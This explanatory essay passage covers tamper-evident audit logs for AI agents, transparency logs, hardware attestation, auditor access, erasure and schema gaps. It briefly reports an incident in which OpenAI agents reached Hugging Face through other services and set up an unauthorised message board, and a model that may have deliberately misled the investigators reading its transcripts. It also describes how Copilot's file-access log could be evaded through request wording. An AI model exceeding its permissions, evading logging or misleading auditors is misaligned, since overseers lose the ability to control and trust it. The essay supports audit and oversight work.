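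The owner of a chain can also rewrite all of it. After changing record 2, the airline can replace `9c03` in record 3 with `21d8`. The digest of record 3 then changes from `e7b5` to `60aa`, and every check passes. By Sharif's benchmarks, this takes about 0.11 milliseconds per record, so the airline could rebuild a day's log of 10,000 records in about a second. Adding a digital signature to each record raises that to about 20 seconds. Signatures can stop an intruder who lacks the signing key, but they can't stop the airline, which has it.

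Only someone who had kept a copy of `e7b5` could tell that the airline had rewritten the log.

### Timestamps and transparency logs

The airline can give that digest to an outside party by sending it to a timestamp authority, which returns a signed statement of when it received the digest. If the airline sends `e7b5` on the day of the booking, it can't later credibly claim that the chain ending in `60aa` is equally old. Sharif makes these timestamps optional and recommends them at the two highest trust levels. Each takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so a busy operator would stamp records in batches. An airline that stamped its latest digest once an hour would have up to an hour to rewrite the newest records undetected.

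A timestamp authority doesn't check whether a log is true or whether it is the only one. The airline could keep two versions, have both stamped on the same day, and decide months later which to show.

A transparency log closes this gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force is developing a general design for such logs called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). Emirdag (2026), in *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT*, adapts it to agents. That document is another internet-draft, and the April version had an expiry date of 15 October. Its procedure has four steps:

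1. The operator records an action, numbers the record, links it to the previous one and signs it.
2. An independent custodian checks the signature, the link and the number, and rejects the record if any of them is wrong.
3. The custodian adds the record to a log that nobody may edit, and returns a signed receipt.
4. An auditor checks the record against the operator's public key and the receipt, without needing the operator's help.

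The custodian must also guarantee that every auditor sees the same log, so the airline can't show one version to the regulator and another to the customer.

Emirdag's chain also makes it possible to detect a withheld session. It covers all the actions of a deployed agent, so a missing session would leave a gap in the numbers. Sharif starts a new chain for each session, so an operator could withhold an entire session without breaking any other chain. The drawback of Emirdag's single chain is that all copies of the agent have to add their records one at a time. At Sharif's figure of about 2 milliseconds for a signed record, one chain could still take 500 records a second, which is plenty for a travel agency.

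Emirdag acknowledges that an operator and a custodian who work together can forge or suppress records. That risk grows if the operator chooses and pays the custodian. The draft is less convincing on actions that never reach the log. It treats a gap in the numbering as evidence of suppression even if an attacker controls the recording software. This works if a record is removed after it is numbered, but an action that the software ignored never had a number, so it leaves no gap.

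Timing is another weak point, because the operator's five minutes to submit a record start when its software captures the action, not when the action happens, and the operator's own clock supplies both times. The format also allows only one record per action and has no outcome for a refusal, so it can't replace Sharif's pairs. It does require an operator identifier, unlike the three formats compared earlier.

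### Hardware attestation

A custodian can show that a record hasn't changed since it arrived, but not that trustworthy software produced it. With hardware attestation, the processor measures the software running on it and signs the result, so an auditor can check whether the airline ran the approved recorder or a modified copy.

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) applies this to agents. The Linux Foundation took over its governance in August 2026 from the company that developed it. *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* (Poireault, 2026) describes a signed record that links the computing environment, the software, the policies in force, the classes of data and the tools that an agent used. TRACE also uses an AMD processor feature that encrypts a virtual machine's memory so that the cloud provider's administrators can't read it. It can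 place the signed records in a SCITT log.

In the flight example, a TRACE record could show that the airline's purchase check was running when its agent issued the ticket, but not that the check was good or that the user had seen the terms. An approved recorder would pass attestation even if it had no field for approvals. The evidence also covers only software on the protected machine. If the airline's agent calls a model on vendor C's servers, vendor C would have to attest to the model separately, and the auditor would have to trust the makers of both processors.

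TRACE's records can miss some of an agent's actions, because the agent may act through a route that the attested software doesn't monitor. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion did this when they reached Hugging Face through other services. The head of the company that developed TRACE therefore went too far in saying that wide adoption would make it possible to prove what agents did. TRACE's software library was downloaded nearly 135,000 times in ten weeks, but that count includes automated downloads and doesn't show how many operators use TRACE.

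### Three ways to give auditors access

If operators sent all their records to a central store, an auditor could join the three companies' records of the flight with a single search. But a thief could do the same with everyone's bookings, and having an independent organisation hold the records wouldn't necessarily make them safer. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March and ran up a large bill. In May, attackers tried to reach its internal data through an entry point it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but calls both incidents near-misses.

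Alternatively, each operator could keep its own records and answer standard queries, such as "list everything your agents did on this system between 9 and 13 July". This exposes much less data, but the auditor has to trust that the answer is complete. If a custodian holds the numbers and digests of all the records, the auditor can check a random sample of those the operator left out. This would probably catch an operator that hid many records but would probably miss a single hidden one. Suppose an operator has 1,000 records for the period and returns 12, and the auditor asks to see 50 of the other 988. If the operator had hidden 40 relevant records, the sample would contain at least one of them about 88% of the time. If it had hidden only one, the chance would be about 5%.

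The auditor could also inspect the records on the operator's premises. This suits full transcripts, which may be too sensitive to copy and too varied for standard queries. But it is slow, and the operator decides who comes in and what they may publish.

A workable arrangement would use queries for most complaints, inspections for serious incidents, and a central store that holds only the numbers and digests. Emirdag's design nearly supports this, because a custodian can check the chain without reading the records' contents. However, its admission rules also require the custodian to check the format of those contents, so a custodian that held only digests would need different rules.

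### How outsiders read OpenAI's records

The investigation after the Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented example of inspection on an operator's premises. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues date the visits to 29–31 July, 5–6 August and 15–16 August. OpenAI had planned only the first visit, and invited the three back to deal with gaps in the data.

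The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, though the investigators looked mostly at the last week. They agreed not to examine several subjects, including OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and how well the company had investigated the problem and planned to fix it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the third visit they had about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had created without permission. They used the message board to test OpenAI's selection, taking 100 messages at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that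 the agents in their transcripts had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although many of the transcripts had small gaps.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately. A structured action log would have let them answer some questions with an ordinary search, though they would still have needed the transcripts to study the agents' reasoning.

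OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed some numbers and details about how it had trained and used the unreleased model. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from over 100 in the private version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They say that OpenAI redacted nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

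These terms fell short of what METR had asked for. On 28 July, the day before the first visit, it published a proposal for independent investigations of this kind. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. The investigation's scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour.

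Another objection the investigators raise to their own work is that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they admit that this affected their judgement during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and say that OpenAI answered questions openly and supplied more data when they asked. Both points are credible, but readers can't check how much the concern changed the text. A regulator with a legal right to the records could examine them without being invited by the company.

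### Newer agreements with evaluators

Some companies have since offered evaluators better terms. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and a workspace, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. But it can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

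*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Under the terms of that earlier review, Anthropic could have blocked it or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. METR had much more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

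| Review | What the evaluators could see | Company's power over the text | What it removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Transcripts and messages that OpenAI supplied | Redaction of non-public information | Some numbers, training details and quotations |
| Anthropic, 20 October | An internal risk report | Veto, and redaction of any part | Nothing |
| Anthropic, 5 November | Extensive non-public information | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

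The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness, because a company has little to remove when evaluators have seen little. METR's right to tell readers about the redactions is more useful. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know which conclusions they have to take on trust.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, argues in a personal capacity that the public shouldn't have to rely on evaluators' judgements it can't examine, because researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). Checking an action log is easier than measuring that risk. Two auditors with the same records should agree on whether a user approved a purchase, and a regulator could publish the test it used even if the records stay private.

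### Personal data and erasure

The airline's records could contain names, travel dates and a request for a wheelchair. Emirdag requires operators to remove sensitive details before signing a record and to add a "redaction receipt" for each detail removed. The receipt contains the field's name, a hash of the original value, the policy behind the removal and the time. If the airline removed a fare limit under its policy on passport numbers, an auditor could see that from the receipt and object. Emirdag also requires at least one receipt in every payment record, so an operator whose payment involved no personal data would have to redact something harmless to get the record accepted.

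Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, people can ask a company to erase their data. The right has exceptions, such as when the law requires the company to keep the data or when somebody needs it for a legal claim. Erasing a record from a hash chain is awkward because it breaks the link to the next record.

Sharif proposes replacing the erased record with a "tombstone". If the airline erased record 2 in the example, the tombstone would keep the record's identifier, its time and the digest of record 1. It would also keep the erased record's own digest, `9c03`, so a checking program could still match it with record 3.

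An airline could misuse erasure to remove the entry showing that nobody had approved the non-refundable terms. The auditor would see that a record had existed, what type it was, and that the airline cited an erasure request, but not whether anyone had made one. A shared schema should require a reference to the request and forbid a company from erasing, on its own, the records of an open dispute.

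In Emirdag's format, each record's header contains a digest of the content, and the chain depends only on the header. An operator could delete the content without breaking the chain. But the custodian may not alter a record after admitting it, so this helps only if the operator keeps the content somewhere else.

Sharif also recommends that the tombstone keep a hash of the erased content to prove the content existed. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's statement that tombstones remove all personal data, since anyone can test guesses against the hash of a short text. Elsewhere, the draft does tell operators to look for hashed personal data too.

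Sharif recommends keeping records for 12 months for high-risk systems and six months for others, counted from the end of the session. Storage costs are a weak reason to delete them sooner because, by the draft's estimate, an agent that writes 10,000 records a day produces 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes in a year. Privacy is a better reason, and it applies mainly to the full messages. An operator could keep the core records for a year but the messages only while customers can still dispute a purchase. If somebody complains, the operator could immediately stop deleting both.

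### Roles and trade secrets

Under role-based access, a person's job determines which records they may open. A role such as "regulator" is too broad, because it would let anyone who holds it open every booking the airline has ever taken. Permission should also depend on the case, the fields and the date. The officer handling the user's complaint could read the records of the user's booking, with other passengers' names withheld, until the case closed. Emirdag similarly limits access to a stated purpose, and recommends a way to check records without seeing their contents. The log should also record each time someone reads it, as Marshall recommended for hospitals.

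Employees need some protection too. When a person overrides an agent, Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or job title instead of a name. The operator would have to keep a list linking pseudonyms to people, or an investigator couldn't find out who made the decision.

Operators will also withhold information as a trade secret. Anthropic gives computing and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material, and says other details could help malicious actors. An ordinary action record contains little of either kind of information. For example, the core identifies the model's configuration but doesn't include the configuration itself. The tool calls are more revealing, since a competitor with enough of them could learn how an airline sets its fares.

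The core's `withheld` code shows an auditor that the operator removed a value, but not why. Each use of the code should come with a reason, such as privacy, security or trade secrecy, and the name of whoever made the decision. An independent reader could then inspect a sample of the withheld values and report how many of the reasons were justified, without publishing the values.

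## What a schema leaves out and how to find it

A custodian can show that nobody has removed or changed a record only if the software wrote that record. An omission is an event that the schema, or the way a company uses it, leaves unrecorded. The log then looks the same as if the event had never happened, so an auditor can easily mistake a gap in the log for a fact about the agent.

### Seven causes

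The table leaves out values that a company hashes or withholds, because those at least leave a mark in the record.

| Cause | Example | What the auditor would wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| No event type exists | An agent reads a customer list, and the schema has no type for reading a file | Nobody opened the list |
| No field exists | A user approves a payment, and the record has no place for approvals | The agent paid without permission |
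| The field is optional and empty | A vendor leaves the list of sources blank | The agent relied on nothing but its instructions |
| The code is too coarse | An agent books a different hotel from the one requested, and the outcome is "success" | The user got the hotel she wanted |
| The operator samples events | The operator keeps one trace in ten and discards the one with a disputed refund | The agent never issued the refund |
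| The record has expired | An agent starts changing prices in March, and by June only the May logs are left | The price changes began in May |
| The record costs extra | The log of opened emails comes only with a premium licence | Nobody read the emails |

Only the committee that writes the schema can add a missing type or field, or a more specific code. Vendors decide whether to fill optional fields, and operators usually decide what to sample, how long to store it and which licence to buy.

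When a schema has no type for an action, software often has to record it under a very broad one. OpenTelemetry's AI conventions define eight standard operation names, including `chat`, `create_agent` and `execute_tool`, but none for reading a file. Monitoring software would probably record a read as `execute_tool`, which is also the natural name for a payment or a deletion.

The reason codes proposed earlier for empty fields can't help when the whole record is missing. Each exported log could therefore come with a short statement of what it covers, such as this invented one:

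```
period:        2026-11-01 to 2026-11-30
types_logged:  pay, contract, send, delegate
types_off:     read
sampling:      none
deletions:     none in this period
licence:       standard, without the email access log
```

If a log's coverage statement says that file reads are not recorded, an auditor who finds none in the log will know that the agent may still have read files. But a coverage statement can list only the action types in the schema, and the vendor may be wrong about its own product.

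### Copilot's missing file names

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant that can answer questions using a company's emails and files. According to Microsoft's documentation, the `AccessedResources` field in Copilot's audit records lists everything Copilot opened to produce an answer. For part of 2025, and probably longer, Copilot sometimes read a file without adding it to the record.

Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio noticed the problem by chance on 4 July 2025, while testing a product that depended on the log, and reported it to Microsoft the same day. His Pistachio article *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* explains that a user could cause the omission deliberately by wording a request in a certain way, and that it could also happen by accident. Copilot's behaviour had already changed by 10 July, and Microsoft told him that the full fix would follow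 on 17 August.

Korman then asked how Microsoft would inform its customers. On 14 August the company told him it had no plans to inform them. It also declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier security teams use to track a known flaw. Microsoft first explained that customers didn't have to take any action, and later that it had rated the flaw "important" rather than "critical".

Michael Bargury, the co-founder of another security company, had shown the problem at a conference in August 2024, before Korman found it and a year before the fix, according to heise online's *AI assistant*. Most of what is public about Microsoft's handling of the case comes from Korman, whose company sells software that looks for suspicious behaviour by employees. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) gives some independent evidence that the fix works. It describes a similar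 request made afterwards, for which the audit record did list the files. That was a single request, so other wordings might still cause the problem.

Suppose a company had investigated an employee who left for a competitor in July 2025. It might have found her conversations with Copilot, seen no files listed and cleared her. Microsoft hadn't told the company which period's records to distrust, so a year later it would still have no reason to doubt that result unless it had come across Korman's article.

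A compulsory field with reason codes might not have prevented this, because software that had lost track of the file would probably have entered `none`, making the record look complete. The wording of a request could change the entry, so the component that opened the file presumably didn't write the log directly. A schema could require that component to write the record, regardless of what the model does with the file's contents.

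Even when the log works, an auditor who searched only for file accesses would miss every read by Copilot, because those reads appear separately as Copilot interactions. Korman thinks separating them is correct, because the user didn't open the file herself.

### The mail log that cost extra

In May and June 2023, a hacking group that investigators link to China broke into mailboxes that Microsoft hosted for 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US Commerce Secretary. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, according to the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel on major cyber incidents.

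The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailbox contents. Microsoft supplied this log only with a premium licence, which the department had bought. The department had used the log to build its own alerts for unusual access, and these went off in mid-June. *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023), by the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that the two agencies knew of no other audit log that would have detected the activity.

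The Commerce Department didn't have the licence. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and initially dated the theft of the department's data to 21 June. Logs Microsoft provided later showed that the group had first got in on 6 June. Microsoft switched on the premium log for the department but couldn't supply earlier entries because it had never collected them. The British victims had no premium log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to verify what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

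Other records had expired or had never existed. Microsoft gave 15 May as the start of the intrusion, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have begun earlier, since the company normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. Microsoft also had no logs showing how the group had stolen the signing key that let it into the mailboxes, and nine months later it still didn't know.

Buying the premium log would not have been enough. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail, and that smaller ones would find this difficult. The State Department had three years of experience with unusual mailbox access when it wrote its alerts.

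The Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for security logs. It proposed a minimum standard that would require a log entry for any access to a customer's business data, including by the cloud company itself. The company would give customers these logs free and keep them for at least six months by default. For systems that hold signing keys, the Board wanted companies to keep logs for at least two years after a key expires.

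In 2023, Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* had already announced that customers worldwide would get a wider range of logs at no extra cost. After a six-month trial, CISA announced in 2024 that every federal agency using Microsoft's audit product would get the expanded logs, whatever its licence. Microsoft would also keep them for 180 days by default instead of 90. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook on using the logs, which may help organisations that have them but don't analyse them.

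Premium customers kept some advantages, including longer retention and faster access to the data, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins broadening free cloud logging capabilities*. Customers with cheaper licences now get the records but may lose them sooner.

AI products raise the same problem. As of February 2026, Microsoft included audit logs for its own Copilots in its standard service. For other companies' AI applications, customers had to turn logging on and pay by the number of records. An auditor who found records of Copilot in a company's logs but none of a rival's agent could therefore wrongly conclude that the staff had used only Copilot.

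### Recording nurses' work

Adding a missing event type isn't always good for the people whose work it describes. *Classifying Nursing Work*, by Bowker, Star and Spasser, describes a profession that hospital records had largely left out. Hospitals often included the cost of nursing in the price of the room. Some removed nurses' notes from a patient's file after discharge, stored them somewhere less accessible, and destroyed them once the deadline for lawsuits had passed.

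In response, researchers in Iowa developed the Nursing Interventions Classification. It originally listed 336 types of nursing work, from giving pain relief through the spine to helping a patient cough. The shared list let hospitals compare nurses' work and researchers study its results. It also gave nurses evidence of what they did, which is useful when a hospital is deciding what to cut.

The same evidence could be used against nurses, because a hospital that sees nursing as a list of separate tasks can hand the "unskilled" ones to cheaper staff. Many nurses also felt that the list misrepresented work that didn't divide neatly into tasks. The Iowa team compromised by defining each intervention but leaving the smaller steps within it vague, so a manager could see that a nurse had carried out an intervention but not exactly how.

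Even a long list doesn't guarantee accurate records. The team suspected that some nurses chose from the options already on the screen instead of searching for the right one. A developer who has to assign a type to each of an agent's tools may do the same.

Bowker and colleagues also explain why it is hard to check that a classification has left out nothing important. Demonstrating a gap requires records of what is missing, but the records contain only what the classification has a place for. An auditor won't find an action that the schema has no place for, however many conforming agent logs they search.

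This also makes it hard to count the patients a medical record system leaves out. Januário's survey shows how many important fields health organisations' systems lacked, but not how many patients had conditions those systems couldn't record. To count them, a researcher would need another source, such as interviews or handwritten notes.

### When a gap protects someone

Korman wanted the log to list every file that Copilot opened, which is plainly better for an investigator. But Office 365 for IT Pros reports a warning from the law firm Redgrave about how such a list could be used in a lawsuit. Copilot may briefly open many files while it looks for an answer, and if the log lists them all, the other side could demand to see even those that contributed nothing to the answer.

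Employees who supervise agents are in a similar position to the nurses. Suppose a schema recorded how long each approval screen stayed open. An investigator could use this to judge whether an employee had time to read the terms before approving a payment. Her manager could also use it to rank employees by speed, and employees would soon learn to approve payments without reading the terms. This is plausible because researchers already use hospital audit logs to measure how long doctors work.

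Users also have reasons to want some gaps in the log. If an agent's log lists every page it read for a user, the list may reveal that she was looking for a divorce lawyer or a cancer clinic. Anyone who later gets the log in a dispute about a hotel booking would learn this.

So the committee shouldn't try to close every gap, but it could publish a list of what it has decided not to record, with the reason for each omission and the question it leaves unanswerable. One entry might read, "We don't record time spent on an approval screen, to avoid monitoring employees. As a result, an auditor can't tell whether the approver read the screen." People could then challenge these decisions, and any omission not on the list would probably be a mistake.

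Other information, such as the list of pages, could go in the separate store for full messages, which the operator deletes sooner. The shared log would then show that the agent had searched the web but would not list the pages.

### Testing with known actions

The most direct way to find accidental omissions is to have an agent do things that the tester already knows about and see what the log contains. A full test has five steps:

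1. The tester lists actions that the agent can take, working from its tools and not from the schema. A list based on the schema would have the same gaps.
2. The agent carries out each action several times in a closed environment that captures everything it does. The tester varies the wording of the requests, since wording alone was enough to affect Copilot's log.
3. The tester waits for the log to fill up, then exports it using the cheapest licence on sale. In 2023, a test of Microsoft's mail service with a premium licence would have found the log in place.
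4. A reviewer who hasn't seen the list reads the log and writes down what the agent did, to what, and with what result.
5. The tester compares the reviewer's account with the list and scores each type of action separately.

The reviewer shouldn't know the list, because a person who knows that an agent booked the wrong hotel will read that mistake into `result: 2`, and a real auditor wouldn't have that knowledge. The tester should also count actions that the reviewer reports but never happened.

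These are invented results for 100 actions:

| Action | Times performed | Found by the reviewer | Found with the right details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Email | 20 | 20 | 14 |
| Handoff to another agent | 20 | 18 | 9 |
| Refused purchase | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| File read | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewer found 70 of the 100 actions, but that total doesn't show that the log is excellent for payments and useless for file reads.

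The tester can also use the pattern to guess the cause. A score of zero suggests that the schema has no type for the action or that someone has switched it off. The 12 refusals out of 20 look more like sampling or an intermittent fault. Where the reviewer found the emails but got six of them wrong, a field may be missing or a code too coarse. The tester can confirm the cause by looking for the missed actions in the log. If an entry is there but the reviewer misread it, the schema didn't make its meaning clear.

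CISA used part of this method when it investigated the mail intrusion. It imitated the intruders' way of extracting email, using access tokens it generated itself because it didn't have the stolen key. It concluded that the intruders could not have avoided creating entries in MailItemsAccessed, so anyone with that log could detect a similar attack.

Researchers at the monitoring company Datadog ran a similar test on Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents (Datadog Security Labs, *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, 2026). They created an agent in August 2025, changed its settings, shared it and published it. They waited 24 hours, then compared the log with Microsoft's list of the events it should contain.

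Four types of event were missing: changes to how users sign in to an agent, changes to the logging of its conversations, sharing, and publication. The missing record of logging changes is especially awkward because Marshall advised hospitals in 2004 always to record changes to what a system logs. The researchers also reported a fifth discrepancy, but Microsoft replied that the event was working as intended and corrected its documentation.

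By mid-October all four types appeared in the log. When Datadog Security Labs repeated the test in November, two were missing again. In later tests those two appeared occasionally or not at all, and in March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Datadog has a commercial interest because it sells tools that rely on these logs, but it published enough detail for others to repeat the test.

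A vendor that passed one test in October could therefore have failed the next in November. Repeating each action within a test also matters, because if software records an action only half the time, a single attempt has a 50% chance of missing the fault, while five attempts have about a 3% chance (0.5^5). Even a perfect score leaves some doubt, since software that lost 14% of payments would still have about a 5% chance of recording all 20 in the table (0.86^20).

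Datadog's comparison also depended on Microsoft's list of events, so it could show that the log fell short of the documentation but was less suited to finding actions that Microsoft had not documented.

### Estimating the rest from two logs

A tester can run an agent through known actions to see how well the software records it. An auditor with the real logs of two companies can also use the overlap between them to estimate how many events neither company recorded. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in the next.

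Suppose an agent sends requests to a booking service for a month. The agent's log contains 900 of these requests, the service's log contains 800, and 720 appear in both. The agent's log therefore has 90% of the requests that the service recorded (720 ÷ 800). If it also has 90% of all the requests, there were about 1,000:

```
total = 900 × 800 ÷ 720 = 1,000
```

The two logs together contain 980 different requests (900 + 800 − 720), which leaves about 20 in neither. Chance alone could put that number between about 10 and 30.

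The auditor can count only events that both companies could have recorded. A request that the agent's own software blocked never reached the service, so it doesn't belong in the calculation.

The method also needs accurate matching. If the auditor failed to match 36 of the 720 shared requests, the estimated total would rise to 1,053, and the estimated number missing from both logs would rise from 20 to 37. Vendors with poor identifiers would therefore appear to lose more events than they do.

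A more serious problem is that the two logs may tend to miss the same events. Suppose 500 of 1,000 requests were easy to record and appear in both logs. The other 500 were harder, and each log has a random half of them. Each log then contains 750 requests, with 625 in common, and the formula gives a total of 900. The auditor would estimate that 25 requests were missing from both logs, when the true number is 125. Separate estimates for the easy and hard requests would give the correct total of 500 for each, so the auditor should estimate each type of action separately.

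The auditor can't make a separate estimate for a type of event that neither schema includes, because there are no records of it to count. Suppose that the agent also read 200 files on the service during the month, and that neither company's schema has a type for reading a file. The logs still contain 900 and 800 events, with 720 in common. The estimate is still 1,000 events, with 20 in neither log, but the true figures are now 1,200 and 220.

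A shared schema makes it more likely that different companies' logs will have the same gaps. Two companies with different formats probably have different gaps, so one may record file reads even if the other doesn't. Once both adopt the same schema, anything its designers forgot will be missing from both logs, and because the logs agree, they will look more complete than they are.

An auditor needs at least one source that doesn't follow the schema, such as the file server's ordinary access log. If that log shows 200 reads under the agent's credential that don't appear in the schema-based log, the auditor has found an event type the schema is missing and can report it to the schema committee. Without such a source, the auditor should report the number of file reads as unknown, not as zero.

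## Who controls the schema

An auditor who finds a gap in the schema can report it to the schema committee, but some members may want to keep the gap. For example, a vendor whose agents buy things without asking for approval has little reason to support a required approval field. Schema capture happens when established vendors control a shared schema and shape it to serve their own interests at the expense of its other users.

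Vendors' employees do most of the work on almost any technical standard, so their presence on a committee doesn't prove that vendors have captured it. An accusation of capture should rest on evidence that outsiders can check.

### A test for capture

A reasonable test requires evidence of control, harm and a weak justification, all for the same decision.

| | Capture | Ordinary influence |
|---|---|---|
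| Control | One vendor, or several with the same interest, could pass or block the decision alone | Other members could have outvoted them |
| Harm | Auditors can't answer a question that they asked the committee to cover | Auditors can answer it, though not in the form they wanted |
| Justification | The stated reason doesn't explain the decision | The stated reason holds up, even if the vendor also benefits |

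Suppose vendors hold seven of a committee's twelve votes and reject a mandatory approval field, citing employees' privacy. A consumer group then proposes replacing the approver's name with a pseudonym. If the vendors accept, they have influenced the schema without capturing it. If they refuse and give no new reason, privacy probably wasn't their real objection. Outsiders can use the counter-offer to test a stated reason without guessing at motives, but the result can still mislead them, because the vendors may have had an honest concern about cost that they never mentioned.

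A missing field isn't evidence of capture by itself, since the committee may simply not have thought of it.

### How a vendor can bend a schema

The easiest way for a vendor to control the schema is to write the first draft. If vendor A's product already records `tool` and `status`, a draft with those two fields requires no work from vendor A but may require months of work from its rivals. The rivals also have to explain why the committee should change a draft that already works. FHIR avoided this problem, perhaps by accident. Grieve modelled his draft on Highrise, a tool for managing business contacts, so no EHR vendor had a head start.

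A vendor that dislikes a field can propose making it optional, which sounds like a compromise, and then never fill it in. It can also comply fully with the core schema but put the most useful information in a private extension that only its own paid tool can read. Investigators had a similar problem with Microsoft's premium mailbox log, although the obstacle there was a licence.

Vendors can also gain control by attending more regularly than other members. Suppose a committee has eight members who work for vendors and attend 95% of meetings, and twelve auditors, academics and consumer advocates who attend 40%. An average meeting then has 7.6 vendor votes and 4.8 others, so the vendors usually win despite holding a minority of the seats. Delay also favors members who have the resources to wait. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* (2012) linked a slowdown in the Internet Engineering Task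 Force's output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts of interest that grew as the internet became commercial.

The number of organisations involved adds to the problem. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, names eight working on AI standards, and more groups appear almost weekly. She found less duplication between W3C and the IETF than one might expect. This is efficient, but it means a consumer group can't follow the whole subject by joining only one of the two.

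A party can influence how a shared log format is used without controlling the specification's text. Whoever owns the only conformance test decides which products pass, and whoever runs an exchange network decides who may connect to it.

Finally, a standards body can charge for the specification. HL7 charged non-members for most of its standards until 2013, and ISO still sells most of its own. A large vendor can easily afford this, but a passenger disputing one ticket would also have to buy the document to find out what `result: 2` means.

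### Why a market leader may resist compatibility

Katz and Shapiro's *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985) presents a model in which firms with large networks tend to oppose product compatibility, even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it.

In the US hospital market, for example, Epic supplied the EHR software in 43.7% of acute-care hospitals in 2025, Oracle Health in 21.9% and Meditech in 14.7%, according to TechTarget's *Health systems delay EHR purchases amid uncertainty, rising AI investment*. If hospitals could exchange records only with others using the same vendor, an Epic hospital could reach about 44% of hospitals and a Meditech hospital about 15%, so a buyer who cared about exchange would prefer Epic. With a common format, both could reach every hospital. This would benefit all the hospitals, but Epic would lose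 its 29-point advantage in reach over Meditech.

The argument doesn't fully apply to agent logs, because nobody chooses a travel agent's software for the number of other companies' logs it can read. A large agent vendor would have other reasons to resist a shared format. A customer with three years of logs that only that vendor's tools can read will find it expensive to leave. Shared outcome codes would also let customers compare vendors' error rates, which would favor vendors with good records over those with bad ones.

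### Epic and the American patient record

Hospitals that use Epic are larger than average and have 56.9% of US hospital beds, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic grows EHR footprint among small health systems*. Epic gained 77 hospitals in 2025 and lost one customer. Particle Health, which is suing Epic, estimates that 81% to 94% of Americans have at least one record in an Epic database, according to WPR's *Federal lawsuit alleges Verona-based Epic Systems violated antitrust law*. Particle has reason to choose a high figure, but Epic says on its website that its US customers treat more than 280 million people, which is roughly the bottom of that range.

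Epic and its rivals first backed different ways of exchanging patient records. In March 2013, Cerner (now Oracle Health), McKesson, athenahealth and others announced CommonWell, a network for finding a patient's records in other organisations' systems. Epic complained that nobody had invited it, while the founders said any vendor could join. Epic then supported Carequality, which began in 2014 and sets common rules so that separate networks can connect. The two groups agreed to link up in December 2016, and hospitals began exchanging records across the link in 2018. Each side could accuse the other of trying to own the network, and the delay harmed patients on both sides.

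In January 2020, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which regulates US health software, was about to finalise a rule requiring electronic health record (EHR) products to release patients' data to apps the patients choose. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, emailed the heads of client hospitals and asked them to sign a letter opposing the rule. About 60 health systems signed.

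Epic's stated reason was privacy. Health privacy law generally stops protecting data once a patient sends it to an ordinary consumer app, and a patient's record may contain details about relatives who never agreed to share them. A 2019 *BMJ* study by Grundy and colleagues supported this concern, finding that 19 of the 24 medicines apps tested shared users' data. ONC still finalised the rule in March 2020, but allowed hospitals and vendors to warn patients about an app's privacy practices. This dealt with part of the privacy problem without blocking the data.

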